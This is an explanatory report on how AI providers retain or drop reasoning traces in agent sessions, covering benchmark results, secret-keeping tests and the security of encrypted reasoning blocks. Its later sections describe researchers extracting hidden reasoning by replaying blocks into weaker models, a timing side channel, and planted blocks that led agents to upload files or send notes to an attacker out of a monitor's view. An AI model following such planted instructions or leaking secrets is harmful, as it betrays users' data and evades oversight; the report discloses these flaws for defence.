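The rules depend on what counts as a turn. Anthropic defines a turn as everything from a user's message to the model's final answer, including any tool calls in between. The deployment agent's three calls are therefore part of one turn, and a second begins if the employee asks it to check the server's error log. The coding-agent deletion study instead counted each model call as a turn.

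During a turn with tools, the agent must send every reasoning block back complete and unmodified. Anthropic explains that the model is still building the same response and needs the reasoning that led to its earlier tool calls. After the next user message, the default depends on the model:

- Claude Opus 4.5 and later, Sonnet 4.6 and later, Haiku 5.5, and the Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from all earlier turns in the context.
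- Older Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku models up to 4.5, keep only the reasoning from the turn in progress. If the agent sends older blocks, Anthropic's server removes them.

A developer can override either default with the `clear_thinking_20251015` setting. Switching models can also remove reasoning, because each model reads only its own reasoning blocks and those of certain other models. A conversation loses its earlier reasoning when it moves from Claude Fable 5.1 to Opus 5.5, but keeps it when it moves the other way through Anthropic's own interface.

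Suppose the deployment agent's model quoted the access token in its reasoning while planning its command. Any of these models would receive that reasoning again at the third call. After the employee's next message, Sonnet 4.5 would no longer receive it, but Sonnet 4.6 would. A company that relied on the removal would lose it by upgrading from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6.

According to OpenAI's *Conversation state*, developers who store the history themselves should send back everything the model produced, including its encrypted reasoning. The setting `reasoning.context: "all_turns"` then lets models that support it receive the available reasoning from earlier turns. OpenAI's older rule was closer to that of the older Claude models. A developer in the forum thread *Responses API Context Management* quotes it as requiring developers to send back all reasoning since the last user message when the agent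 returns a tool output. Reasoning from older turns didn't reach the model even if the developer sent it.

*Deletion Sensitivity Is a Property of the Model* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) summarises Google's and DeepSeek's rules for earlier reasoning. Google returns encrypted "thought signatures" and doesn't check whether developers send back those from old turns, although it warns that leaving them out can degrade results. DeepSeek returns its reasoning as plain text, advises developers to discard it, and ignores it if they send it back. However, DeepSeek-v4-Flash keeps earlier reasoning when the conversation uses tools, according to *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026). These rules change quickly. Li and colleagues list Anthropic as removing reasoning from old turns, but only its older models still do.

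Providers chose these defaults for continuity, cost and caching. Anthropic says that keeping the traces helps the model continue its reasoning and lets the server reuse earlier computation, but takes up more of the context. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* gives "maximum intelligence and lowest cost" as the aim of returning reasoning. The defaults do little for secrecy, because the company's transcript keeps the encrypted copy of a removed trace, just as it keeps cleared tool outputs.

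### Two tests on one benchmark

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests whether a model makes the right tool calls. In its multi-turn tasks, a user makes several requests in a row. In *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026) ran these tasks with and without the earlier reasoning in the context. Keeping the reasoning improved the results of two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by about 2–5%.

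That gain is not much larger than the noise. In the same study, changing only the random seed could shift a multi-turn score by about 3%, so Liu and colleagues averaged three seeds. The format of the history mattered more. Agents scored about 6–8% higher when they wrote the history as separate messages in the model's own format than when they pasted it into a single user message.

Li and colleagues used the same benchmark with eight open models. They compared keeping all reasoning, dropping it from every earlier turn, and dropping it from only the first 40% of turns. All three conditions kept the messages, tool calls, tool outputs and reasoning from the turn in progress. They tested each model in each condition with three seeds, for a total of 72 experimental cells. The benchmark's own checker scored the results and was not given the condition.

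| Model | Solved with reasoning kept | Solved with it dropped | Change in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2-32B | 51.8% | 0.5% | −51.3 (−55.3 to −47.2) |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 19.2% | 2.7% | −16.5 (−20.1 to −13.1) |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 29.1% | 27.8% | −1.3 (−3.9 to +1.3) |
| Ling-mini-2.0 | 15.3% | 15.3% | +0.1 (−4.1 to +4.3) |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.3% | 40.5% | +0.2 (−2.6 to +3.0) |
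| Qwen3-8B | 34.4% | 34.9% | +0.5 (−2.2 to +3.2) |
| Qwen3-14B | 34.4% | 37.4% | +3.1 (+0.4 to +5.8) |
| R1-Distill-14B | 0.9% | 4.9% | +3.9 (+2.9 to +5.1) |

Model size doesn't explain the differences. Three of the models have 32 billion parameters, and dropping old reasoning made almost no difference to two of them, but the third's performance collapsed. The researchers varied the amount of deleted reasoning only on Qwen3-32B, where it made little difference. That model solved between 53.0% and 56.5% of a smaller set of tasks whether they deleted none, some or all of its old reasoning.

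The models also behaved differently when they lost their reasoning. Baichuan-M2-32B tended to stop early. It normally completed one task in four calls, but made only one without its old reasoning. Qwen3-8B could rebuild its plan, though in one task this took 410 calls instead of six. R1-Distill-14B did worst when its reasoning disappeared partway through. It repeated an identical call in 66.4% of those sessions, compared with 16.8% when it kept all its reasoning, and in one session it listed the same directory 418 times.

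The gain for R1-Distill-14B is somewhat doubtful. The model solved almost nothing in either condition, and the researchers excluded as invalid 530 of the 2,382 sessions in which its reasoning was kept. Small tests can also be misleading. In an earlier trial of GLM-Z1-32B with 40 tasks, the loss appeared to be ten points, but with 794 tasks it was 1.3 points and could have been zero.

Liu and colleagues found that keeping reasoning helped Qwen3-8B, but Li and colleagues found no benefit. The results may differ because Li and colleagues always kept the reasoning from the current turn. If Liu and colleagues removed that too in their version without reasoning, theirs was a harsher test. The system prompts and other settings may also have differed, and Liu and colleagues found that a few extra instructions in the system prompt could improve scores substantially.

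### Current reasoning and old notes

A reasoning trace could help because writing it improves the next action, or because the model can consult it later. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separates these effects. Its agent has to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background program flips the lock on one file and reports which file it changed, but not whether that file is now locked. The agent can always work this out because all the events stay in its context.

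The researchers measured the violation rate $V$, the share of the agent's attempts to move or delete a file that were aimed at a locked one. They then compared two differences:

$$\Delta_{\text{writing}}=V_{\text{no reasoning}}-V_{\text{reasoning dropped}},\qquad
\Delta_{\text{keeping}}=V_{\text{reasoning dropped}}-V_{\text{reasoning kept}}.$$

In the "dropped" condition, the agent reasons before each command, but its context contains none of its earlier reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, over 500 episodes per condition, writing the reasoning reduced violations by 20.9 percentage points. Keeping it in context reduced them by another 0.5 points, with an interval that included zero. Writing also had the larger effect for the newer Qwen3.5-9B, although the effect of keeping could be up to 44% as large.

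Keeping old reasoning helped more when the agent didn't reason before acting. In a separate test on saved decisions, keeping it reduced violations per 100 decisions from 5.25 to 1.25 for Qwen3-8B and from 9.75 to 1.25 for Qwen3.5-9B. It also helped in longer tasks. With sixteen commands instead of eight, Qwen3-8B with reasoning on had a violation rate of 4.6% without its old reasoning and 1.7% with it. The 95% interval for that difference was 0.6 to 5.1 points.

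However, old notes can become outdated. The researchers chose moments when the agent had correctly written that a file was unlocked, then had the background program lock it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases when its earlier messages stayed in the context, but in only 10 when they were removed. With fresh reasoning and the earlier messages still there, it moved the file in 21 cases. An agent that works with changing data may therefore do better without some of its old conclusions, at least if it doesn't check them.

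The task was small, both models came from one developer, and the record of events stayed available throughout. Mouseli and Moayedi expect old reasoning to matter more when an agent also clears or summarises its earlier observations.

### The cost of dropping a trace

Wisznia, Groba Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Think or Remember*, ran agents from the same starting points with earlier reasoning either kept or dropped. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, dropping it reduced the share of correct answers by 9 to 23 percentage points on four models, and the interval for each model excluded zero. On ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, dropping it did not clearly change how many tasks four Qwen3 models solved, but OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b solved 3 of 88 tasks with its earlier reasoning and 20 without it.

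That last result came from histories in a custom format, so it may reflect the format more than the value of old reasoning. The researchers also ran the two conditions in a fixed order, and repeating a run didn't always produce the same result.

As with tool outputs, dropping a trace doesn't always save money, because the server has to reprocess the answer that followed it. Wisznia and colleagues express the cost of a run as

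$$C=cN+\beta Q,$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens the model processes, $Q$ is the number of times a token looks back at another, and $c$ and $\beta$ are the costs of each. Suppose a trace of $r$ tokens follows $H$ tokens of history and precedes an answer of $a$ tokens. Keeping the trace adds a small cost to every later token. Dropping it adds a one-time cost for reprocessing the answer. The two are equal after

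$$L^*=\frac{a}{r}\left(\frac{c}{\beta}+H+\frac{a+1}{2}\right)$$

further tokens, and keeping the trace is cheaper until then. For the model Qwen3.6-27B, with 20,000 tokens of history and a 2,000-token trace, $L^*$ is about 500 tokens if the answer has seven tokens. If the trace leads to a 4,000-token command, keeping it is cheaper for the next 290,000 tokens.

Dropping earlier reasoning can cost more than keeping it if the server reuses its work on text the model wrote, but can cost less if the server reuses nothing. On the same recorded ScienceWorld runs of Qwen3-8B, dropping the reasoning cost 1.74 times as much as keeping it with full reuse, but only 0.34 times as much with none. The most expensive schedule kept only the latest five traces. It cost about four times as much as keeping them all, because every new trace pushed out an old one and forced the server to reprocess the text that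 followed the removed trace.

It may be better to drop the whole history between unrelated tasks. When Qwen3-8B carried its history, including its reasoning, from one ScienceWorld task to the next, it solved 17 of 96 new tasks. It solved 30 in fresh sessions, although these cost more. A fresh session also removes any old passwords from the context, so dropping the history can improve both secrecy and performance.

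### Why the results differ

Training probably explains much of the difference between models, since some were trained with their earlier reasoning in the context and others without it. The standard prompt templates for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 remove earlier reasoning, which may be why Qwen3 models did so well without it in the larger BFCL study. Li and colleagues also suspect training, but they didn't test it. Baichuan-M2-32B still had all its tool calls and their results when its success rate fell to 0.5%, so the missing reasoning alone can't easily explain the collapse. The prompts may have been too different from those it was trained on.

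Whether old reasoning helps at all can depend on the format of the interaction. Chen, Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3.8-Flash conversational tasks such as bargaining and persuasion. In one condition, the model talked through ordinary messages. In another, it made every remark through a tool call and received the other person's reply as a tool output.

| Measure | Messages, reasoning dropped | Messages, reasoning kept | Tool calls, reasoning kept |
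|---|---|---|---|
| Social goals (score) | 8.19 | 8.01 | 8.66 |
| Emotional support (score from 0 to 4) | 1.69 | 1.61 | 1.90 |
| Donation obtained (of $2) | $0.68 | $0.67 | $0.76 |
| Bargaining margin | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.73 |

Keeping the reasoning in ordinary messages helped only with bargaining. With tool calls, the model did better on every measure and wrote less reasoning before each remark. The comparison covers one model talking with simulated speakers, but it shows that a result from a chat interface may not apply to an agent that works through tools.

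Earlier reasoning matters more in tasks where it contains information the agent can't easily find elsewhere. On HotpotQA, the agent has to combine facts from different articles, and its partial conclusions may appear only in its reasoning. In ScienceWorld, the simulator's replies already record much of what has happened. Coding agents seem closer to the ScienceWorld case, since the deletion study found that they performed much better without their reasoning than without their tool outputs. A developer still has to test the particular model and format, because a default that is harmless for one model can severely reduce another's performance.

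### Keeping a secret in Hangman

An agent sometimes needs its earlier reasoning to keep a secret. In Hangman, the host chooses a word and reveals the positions of correctly guessed letters. If a model hosting the game chooses GAME in its reasoning and that reasoning then disappears, the next context contains no record of the choice.

Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, argue that a host who sees only the public conversation can't play properly. Suppose the game has reached `_ A _ E`:

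1. GAME and CAKE both fit the public conversation $H$.
2. The player guesses K. If the word is CAKE, the host must put K in third place. If it is GAME, the host must reply that there is no K.
3. The host has the same information in both cases, so it draws its reply $y$ from the same distribution, $\pi(y\mid H,\text{K})$.
4. One distribution can't give the correct reply with certainty in both cases.

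If the host wrote its word in the public conversation, the user would see it. Baldelli and colleagues conclude that the agent needs private working memory, a store that lasts between calls and that the user can't see.

The proof shows only that such a host can't be consistent for every possible word, which is slightly less than the paper claims. A program that always chose GAME, or calculated the same word from the opening message each time, could be consistent without memory. The argument therefore applies to an agent that chooses freely and can't reproduce its choice.

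The researchers tested this with Hangman and with a medical exercise in which the agent plays a patient with a hidden condition. After four rounds, they split the conversation into several branches. In one, they asked the agent for its secret. In each of the others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate, using five candidates that all fitted the conversation so far. The agent passed if it hadn't already revealed the secret and confirmed only the word or condition it named in the first branch. Each percentage in this table comes from 50 conversations, with the Hangman result first and the medical result second:

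| Design | GPT-OSS-20B | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public conversation only | 2 / 2 | 12 / 26 | 4 / 12 | 12 / 14 |
| Best of four existing memory systems | 6 / 4 | 14 / 50 | 6 / 20 | 8 / 28 |
| All earlier reasoning kept | 94 / 66 | 82 / 54 | 94 / 16 | 98 / 82 |
| Private memory, model chooses when to update | 50 / 46 | 72 / 50 | 12 / 14 | 78 / 26 |
| Private memory, updated by fixed steps | 76 / 70 | 98 / 96 | 92 / 18 | 100 / 56 |

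Existing memory systems mostly failed because they store and search what people have said, and the secret never appeared in the conversation. Keeping every trace usually worked but used about ten times as many tokens as the other methods. Private working memory was typically under 100 tokens, with sections for plans, facts and current inferences. In the version shown, the model rewrites the whole memory each time and receives it again with the next message. Updating the memory by fixed steps worked better than letting the model choose when to update it.

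Qwen3-32B did badly in the medical exercise even when it kept all its reasoning, because it often named the condition during the conversation. Private memory can preserve a secret without preventing the agent from revealing it.

Baldelli and colleagues say that standard chat interfaces discard reasoning between turns, and they document the failure in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under Anthropic's current rules, Sonnet 4.5 is one of the models that keep reasoning only from the current turn. Newer Claude models keep earlier reasoning by default, which resembles the condition with all reasoning kept, so they may play better without a separate memory.

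Private working memory isn't a safe place for a password because the model reads it at every step, and so does the provider if the model runs on the provider's servers. The Hangman test depends on the agent naming its secret word when asked, and the agent has to read the word to answer correctly. An agent doesn't have to read an access token, because a broker can use the token on its behalf.

### What remains after the trace is gone

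Dropping the trace that quotes the access token would leave the token's other copies in place, as clearing does. The agent's conclusions can also be copied outside its reasoning. An agent that has worked out which customer made a complaint may put the name in a message, search for it or save it in a notes file. Several newer Claude models also write short progress updates between tool calls, and an interface can display summaries of these updates while the reasoning stays hidden.

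Mouseli and Moayedi's tests show that much of a model's reasoning can reach its ordinary messages. In the runs they used to test old reasoning, 72% of Qwen3-8B's replies and 83% of Qwen3.5-9B's contained a short note about the model's reasoning. For agents that didn't reason afresh, keeping only the replies gave nearly all the benefit of keeping the full traces. Qwen3-8B's violations fell to 1.5 per 100 decisions with only the replies kept and to 1.25 with everything kept. Someone who read only the replies could therefore have learned many of the conclusions in the deleted reasoning.

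The model can also reach the same conclusion again after it is deleted. The reasoning agent in the lock experiment lost its earlier traces, so before every command it worked out the state of the locks again from the event history. If a model infers from an employee's calendar and emails that she is ill, deleting that inference achieves little while the calendar and emails remain. The model can't derive a random access token from other information, but deleting the token from the reasoning helps only if the agent can't reach another copy.

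## Encrypted reasoning blocks stored by the client

An encrypted reasoning block can keep a copy of the deployment agent's access token in the transcript, where the company can't find or mask it. Until the summer of 2026, an outsider who obtained such a block could often get one of the provider's models to write out the block's contents.

### Why the client stores text it can't read

Providers hide reasoning mainly to stop competitors from training their own models on it, a practice called distillation. A full reasoning trace is better training material than the answer alone because it includes the intermediate steps. Hiding the trace also lets a model think about harmful information without revealing it to the user.

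A provider could keep the reasoning on its own servers, but its interface is normally stateless, and some customers do not let it retain anything. The client, here the company's agent program, therefore stores the encrypted reasoning and sends it back so that the model can continue.

As of July 2026, no provider had described its encryption in detail, according to Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*. The blocks appear to use authenticated encryption, which turns a reasoning trace $r$ into a ciphertext $c$ and a tag $t$:

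$$(c,t)=\mathrm{Enc}_k(n,r,a).$$

Here $k$ is the provider's secret key and $n$ is a number that the provider should use only once with that key. The associated data $a$ isn't necessarily secret and can record facts such as which model wrote the block. If the client changes the ciphertext or the associated data, the tag no longer matches and the server rejects the block.

Encryption keeps the block secret, since the client can't recover the reasoning without the key. The authentication tag protects its integrity, since the client can't alter the reasoning unnoticed. Neither ties the block to a particular conversation, account or model. That requires binding, in which the provider records the block's origin and compares it with each new request. Without binding, anyone with a copy of the block can use it, as with a bearer token.

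### Green's replay tests

The cryptographer Matthew Green came across these blocks in May 2026, when an OpenClaw agent he was connecting to Claude returned a signature error. He reports in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (Green, 2026) that any change to a block from OpenAI or Anthropic produced an error, but both providers accepted unchanged blocks in the wrong order, in other sessions and in other people's accounts. OpenAI's blocks also worked across models, while the Claude models were more restrictive. Green inferred that each provider was probably using a single key for all its customers.

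A server can accept a block without the model using it, and most of the replayed blocks had no visible effect. But in one test, a model reasoned about a social security number in a session on one account, and the same number then appeared in a session on a different account. Green could not get a model to reveal a secret it had originally been told to withhold. The model mostly followed that instruction even after he moved the block to a new session.

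Green also found a way to learn secrets without decrypting or replaying a block. The block's length, the number of reasoning tokens and the response time all indicate how much the model reasoned. If that amount depends on a secret, an outsider can learn the secret one bit at a time, much as a series of yes-or-no answers can identify a value that FIDES hides. He reports extracting secrets from an application's instructions this way, in a deliberately artificial set-up. Better encryption wouldn't fix this, and he thinks a model that reasons about a secret will almost certainly leak something.

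Green reported the replays and the timing leak to both companies. By his account, OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce his results, and the scripts he then sent arrived too late. Anthropic told him it saw no security implications in either finding but might add a warning for developers to its documentation. Panfilov and colleagues attribute the view that there were no security implications to "the providers", but Green's post attributes it only to Anthropic. He advised both companies to stop blocks from working across sessions and accounts, although he couldn't say what harm such reuse might do.

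### Recovering the hidden text

By early July, Panfilov and colleagues had exploited encrypted reasoning blocks to recover hidden reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The blocks they used worked across sessions, users and often models.

The extraction worked mainly because some models could read other models' encrypted reasoning blocks. A provider's strongest models had training and filters that made them refuse to reveal their reasoning, but its smaller models had weaker protection, and many of them could read the stronger models' blocks. The researchers got the smaller models to write out the reasoning in those blocks. This didn't require breaking the encryption, because the provider's server decrypted each block before giving it to the model. Among the Claude models tested, only Fable 5 produced blocks that no other model could read. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could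 read blocks from all earlier generations, and every Gemini model tested could read blocks from all the others.

To check the recovered text, the researchers compared its length with the number of reasoning tokens the provider had reported, using 120 programming problems per model. In a blog post about the work, Panfilov and colleagues report a median ratio of 1.00 for all three providers, and between 82% and 89% of traces were within 5% of their original length. The recovered traces were about five times as long as the summaries users normally see.

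A model inventing the text would be very unlikely to match the length so closely on so many problems, so the smaller models had almost certainly read the blocks. But matching lengths don't show that every word is right. A recovered password with one wrong character may have the right number of tokens and still be useless. The researchers had no original traces to compare with, and acknowledge that they can't guarantee an exact match.

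### Secrets in public logs

Developers often publish agent sessions so that others can reproduce their work. Panfilov and colleagues collected such sessions from GitHub and Hugging Face, decoded every reasoning block in them and used a language model to label the sensitive items.

| Count | What it covers |
|---|---|
| 6,708 | Public sessions that still contained reasoning blocks |
| 315,320 | Decoded blocks |
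| 1,028 (0.3%) | Blocks with at least one sensitive item |
| 328 (4.9%) | Sessions with at least one sensitive item |
| 912 | Distinct sensitive items, including those from benchmark runs |
| 704 | Distinct sensitive items from genuine user sessions |
| 64 | Items among those 704 that were absent from the visible chat |

The share of sessions is much higher than the share of blocks because an average session contained 47 blocks. The 4.9% isn't a rate for ordinary users, since the sample included benchmark runs.

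The paper's abstract also gives totals of 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials. These add up to 549, fewer than the 704 items from genuine sessions alone. They are most likely two of the three categories that make up the 912, which would leave 363 items in the third. Benchmark runs contributed much of the personal information, because some benchmarks give the agent an invented person with a passport and a payment card. The genuine sessions contained 62 API keys, 33 passwords, 24 access tokens and seven private keys.

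Of the 704 items from genuine sessions, 640 also appeared in the visible chat. Anyone who downloaded those logs could have found these items without decrypting a block, so most of the exposure came from people publishing secrets in plain text. The 640 matches are also better evidence than the token counts that the recovered text is accurate, provided that the smaller models received the blocks without the chat.

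The remaining 64 items, about 9%, are the ones a user or redactor could not have found. Some may have come from an agent's long-term memory, and others may have been in the chat until the user removed them before publishing. They are the hardest to verify because they have no visible copy to compare against. A few could be mistakes by the model that transcribed them.

Panfilov and colleagues expect private transcripts to contain more secrets than public ones. This seems likely, because people have less reason to clean a log they don't plan to share, but nobody has measured it.

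### When cleaning a log adds a secret

Some of the secrets entered the blocks because the user had asked the agent to remove them. To clean a conversation, the model has to read the full history and identify what is sensitive, often by listing the values in its hidden reasoning. In one published session, GPT-5.2 Codex was preparing a repository for GitHub, and its reasoning repeated the API keys it was supposed to remove.

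The same thing could happen with the deployment agent. Suppose the employee wants to show the session to a colleague at another company and asks the agent to replace the access token everywhere. The agent edits `deploy.log` and writes a clean version of the chat, which removes every visible copy of the token. But while planning these edits, the model may have written the token into a new reasoning block at the end of the transcript. The employee can't check because the block is encrypted, and a search for the token finds nothing.

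The summary that accompanies a block also can't reliably show whether the block contains a token, because the summary could easily omit it. Panfilov and colleagues found many summaries that misrepresented the reasoning. On one competition problem, the summary of Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning described a step-by-step solution but omitted that the recovered trace began by recalling the problem and stating its answer.

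Panfilov and colleagues therefore advise users to strip all reasoning blocks from a log before sharing it if the agent has handled anything private. Nobody can then resume the session with its original reasoning, but this doesn't affect a colleague who only wants to read the session. An ordinary program can remove the blocks, so no model has to handle the secrets again. A company that has already shared a log with its blocks should assume that somebody has read them, and should replace the credentials.

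### Approximating a trace without the block

An outsider can also imitate hidden reasoning without obtaining the block. Panfilov and colleagues describe Trace Inversion, a method from Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov's *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026). Zhang and colleagues collected GPT-5.4 mini's answers and reasoning summaries for 10,000 questions, then trained a separate model to write long reasoning traces that fitted those answers and summaries.

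Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, scored 76.0% on a set of mathematics problems after training with the invented traces, compared with 68.4% after training on the answers alone. The result covers only one small model and one benchmark, but it shows that a provider can't fully prevent distillation by encrypting its traces, because the answers and summaries already reveal a lot.

Trace Inversion is much less dangerous to a company's secrets than recovering the original text. It produces reasoning that could have led to the answer, whereas the July attack produced something close to the reasoning the model actually wrote. Trace Inversion's output might include a conclusion that the answer implies, such as which customer made a complaint, but it can't include a random access token that appeared only in the hidden trace.

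### Instructions hidden in a block

Because blocks were not bound to a conversation, attackers could also put text into somebody else's session. The tag shows that one of the provider's models wrote a block, but not that it did so in the current conversation. An attacker could therefore plant a block containing hostile instructions in a shared session, and when someone else continued that session, the model would treat them as its own earlier reasoning.

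Panfilov and colleagues demonstrated this twice. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a script that edited a presentation and also uploaded the file to an outside server. In the other, Opus 4.7 continued a long research task and sent its notes to the attacker after every change. The demonstrations don't measure how often such an attack would succeed. But it would have been hard to stop with the usual defences against prompt injection, because neither the user nor a program that monitors the visible conversation can read the instructions.

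Green had warned of a related risk for chat application developers. Users who can insert their own structured data into the conversation might add reasoning blocks from elsewhere, so the application has to filter what it accepts.

### Server storage and binding

The most thorough fix would be to keep the reasoning on the provider's server and give the client only a random identifier, so a stolen transcript would contain nothing to decrypt. But the provider would need more storage and a more complicated system, and customers who don't want it to retain their data would object. Anthropic's message threads keep conversations on its servers, but Anthropic introduced them to make long conversations faster.

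If the client keeps the blocks, the provider can bind them. The simplest step is to put the account's identifier into the associated data and reject any block that another account sends. Panfilov and colleagues would also link each block to its session and to the block before it. If $r_j$ is the reasoning in block $j$, the next block's associated data would contain

$$a_{j+1}=H\big(\text{user}\,\|\,\text{session}\,\|\,H(r_j\,\|\,s_2)\,\|\,s_1\big),$$

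where $H$ is a hash function and $s_1$ and $s_2$ are salts, extra values that make the hashes harder to guess from likely contents. A single stolen block would then be useless, because the server would also require the session it came from.

Strict binding interferes with legitimate uses, such as branching a conversation to try two approaches, switching to a cheaper model, or replacing old messages with a summary. If every block must follow its exact predecessor, deleting one breaks the chain. Panfilov and colleagues suggest the server could check only that the surviving blocks are in the right order, and keep enough information to verify unbroken stretches when needed.

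They also propose that a server never accept the same block twice, even within a session. Taken literally, this rule would break ordinary agents, because an agent that stores its own history resends each block with every later call.

Binding new blocks doesn't protect those that are already public. To do that, the provider would have to retire its old keys and refuse every block made with them. The rightful owners then couldn't resume their old sessions unless the provider checked their identity and issued replacement blocks.

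### Anthropic's current checks

Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) date its main changes to between 1 September and 9 November. Anthropic now applies three limits, which cover different models:

| Limit | Claude models | If a block fails |
|---|---|---|
| Same earlier conversation | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 for every account; Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 for accounts created since 31 August 2026 | The request fails, or the server drops the block if the developer has chosen that |
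| Same or linked account | Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 | The server drops the block and continues |
| Compatible model | Each model reads its own blocks and those of certain others | The server ignores or drops the block and continues |

In a prefix check, the server compares the instructions, tools and messages before a reasoning block with those that were there when the model wrote it. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that users could get Claude to print its reasoning by editing the conversation before a block, and that distillers do this on a large scale with thousands of fake accounts. Anthropic applied the check to new accounts first because it saw the most abuse there.

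The account limit is also meant to protect the reasoning in a shared or leaked transcript. This protection is weaker between colleagues than between companies, because Anthropic automatically links accounts in the same parent organisation. An employee of the booking company who found a colleague's transcript could probably still continue the session with its reasoning intact.

The model limits mostly allow stronger or newer models to read blocks from weaker or older ones, but not the reverse. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 can read each other's blocks, but no other model can. This removes the weakness that made the July attack practical, at least for the newest models. Some smaller models can still read blocks from older, larger ones, and the account limit doesn't cover blocks from earlier models. To protect these older blocks, Anthropic has to rely more on its filters and on the models' refusal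 to reveal reasoning.

The blog post by Panfilov and colleagues describes the repairs more broadly, giving the example of providers changing their blocks so that each works only in its original conversation and with the model that produced it. Anthropic's limits are narrower than that, according to its documentation. The post doesn't specify which repairs OpenAI and Google made.

All the providers acknowledged the report, and by August 2026 the researchers could no longer repeat their attacks. The July success rates therefore describe the flaw as it was originally. The failed repeats show that the providers blocked those particular methods, but they don't rule out variations that would work.

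### Deleting a secret from a checked conversation

The prefix check makes it harder for the company to remove its own secrets from the stored transcript. On a model with the check, replacing the access token in an old tool output with a placeholder invalidates every later reasoning block, and by default the next request fails.

Anthropic offers several ways to continue, and each has a drawback:

- The company can leave the transcript alone and have Anthropic's server clear the tool output. The blocks stay valid because the check compares what the client sent, but the agent keeps uploading the token.
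- It can replace the token and let the server drop the affected blocks. Anthropic then no longer receives the token in that tool output, but the model loses its later reasoning and may have to write much of it again, which costs more.
- It can start a new conversation from a summary, with no old blocks. Anthropic recommends this for most work and considers it about as effective as more elaborate methods. The summary has to leave out the token.

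If the token is in a reasoning block, the company can delete that block and all earlier ones without invalidating the later ones. Deleting only that block would invalidate every later one, because each block records the one before it. The company can't read the blocks, so it may not know which one contains the token. Revoking the token is simpler and makes every copy harmless, including any in the encrypted blocks.

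### Limits of any encrypted block

The model still has to read its earlier reasoning to continue from it. A user can send back a complete, unedited conversation with a new message added, and this passes every check because normal conversations work the same way. If the new message gets the model to reveal its reasoning, neither encryption nor binding helps. Anthropic may refuse such requests on several of its newer models, but it has to recognise them first. Panfilov and colleagues therefore call encrypted reasoning "semi-hidden" and advise against storing anything confidential in it.

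Panfilov and colleagues also question whether providers should encrypt reasoning at all. Encryption can improve safety. In one of their tests, Opus 4.8 gave a harmless answer about car theft, while its hidden reasoning contained details that could have helped a thief. But encryption also prevents users from finding their own data or spotting planted instructions. The researchers suggest that providers could delete the reasoning after each turn, or stop encrypting it for older models so that more people could examine how those models reason.

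If the deployment agent's reasoning were readable, a redactor such as SlotGuard could scan the trace for the access token before it entered the transcript, as it does with tool outputs. But competitors could then train on the trace, so the large American providers are unlikely to offer readable reasoning for their best models.

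## Reconstructing deleted information from what remains

Suppose the company keeps using the deployment token and deletes every copy it knows about. It masks the token in the old tool outputs, strips the reasoning blocks and empties `deploy.log`. Someone might still recover the token by one of four routes:

| Route | In the deployment example | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving copy | A backup contains the old `deploy.log` | Deleting the backup |
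| Derived copy | The agent's report to the employee quotes the token | Finding the report and rewriting it |
| Separate parts | The deployment program printed half of the token when it started and the other half when it finished | Deleting either half |
| Repeated work | The agent opens `deploy.env` again | Taking the token out of the file |

Revoking the token would make all four harmless, but a company can't revoke a customer's home address.

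Some systems keep a copy on purpose. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how agents store long-term memories, describes Kumiho, a design that keeps every old version of a memory. Kumiho leaves outdated versions out of normal searches but returns them on explicit request. This helps auditors but might surprise a user who asked for a deletion.

An agent's behaviour can also reveal parts of a secret, since a series of visible yes-or-no decisions can narrow down a value. Repeated work includes reopening a file and drawing a deleted conclusion again from the same evidence. Trace Inversion, which invents reasoning to fit an answer, is a looser form of reconstruction.

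### Agents that saw a secret and agents that didn't

An agent that gives the right answer after a deletion may have kept the information or may have guessed. Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, separated the two by running each test twice, once with an agent that had received a secret and once with a matched agent that never had. The secrets were invented codes belonging to invented users. Each test had four steps:

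1. One agent stores a message containing the secret. The other stores a neutral message in its place.
2. Both agents build a summary of their stored messages.
3. Both delete the original message and keep the summary.
4. A tester asks each agent for the secret. Only an exact match counts as a recovery.

The recovery gap is the difference between the two recovery rates:

$$\Delta = P(\text{recovery after exposure and deletion})-P(\text{recovery without exposure}).$$

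There were 200 users in each of two test sets. The second set used kinds of secrets, wording and vocabulary that the researchers had held back during development. With the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a single direct question, the gap was 0.680 on the first set and 0.640 on the second. The agents that had never seen the secret recovered nothing, so these gaps are simply the recovery rates of the exposed agents:

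| How the messages gave the secret | Recovered, first set | Recovered, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 48 of 50 | 44 of 50 |
| Several times, in different words | 38 of 50 | 36 of 50 |
| Along with related clues | 50 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| In parts, across separate messages | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| All | 136 of 200 | 128 of 200 |

Without the last group of users, the agents recovered about 91% and 85% of the secrets. Asking more questions made little difference, since 3,081 of the 3,088 recoveries across all strategies came from the first question.

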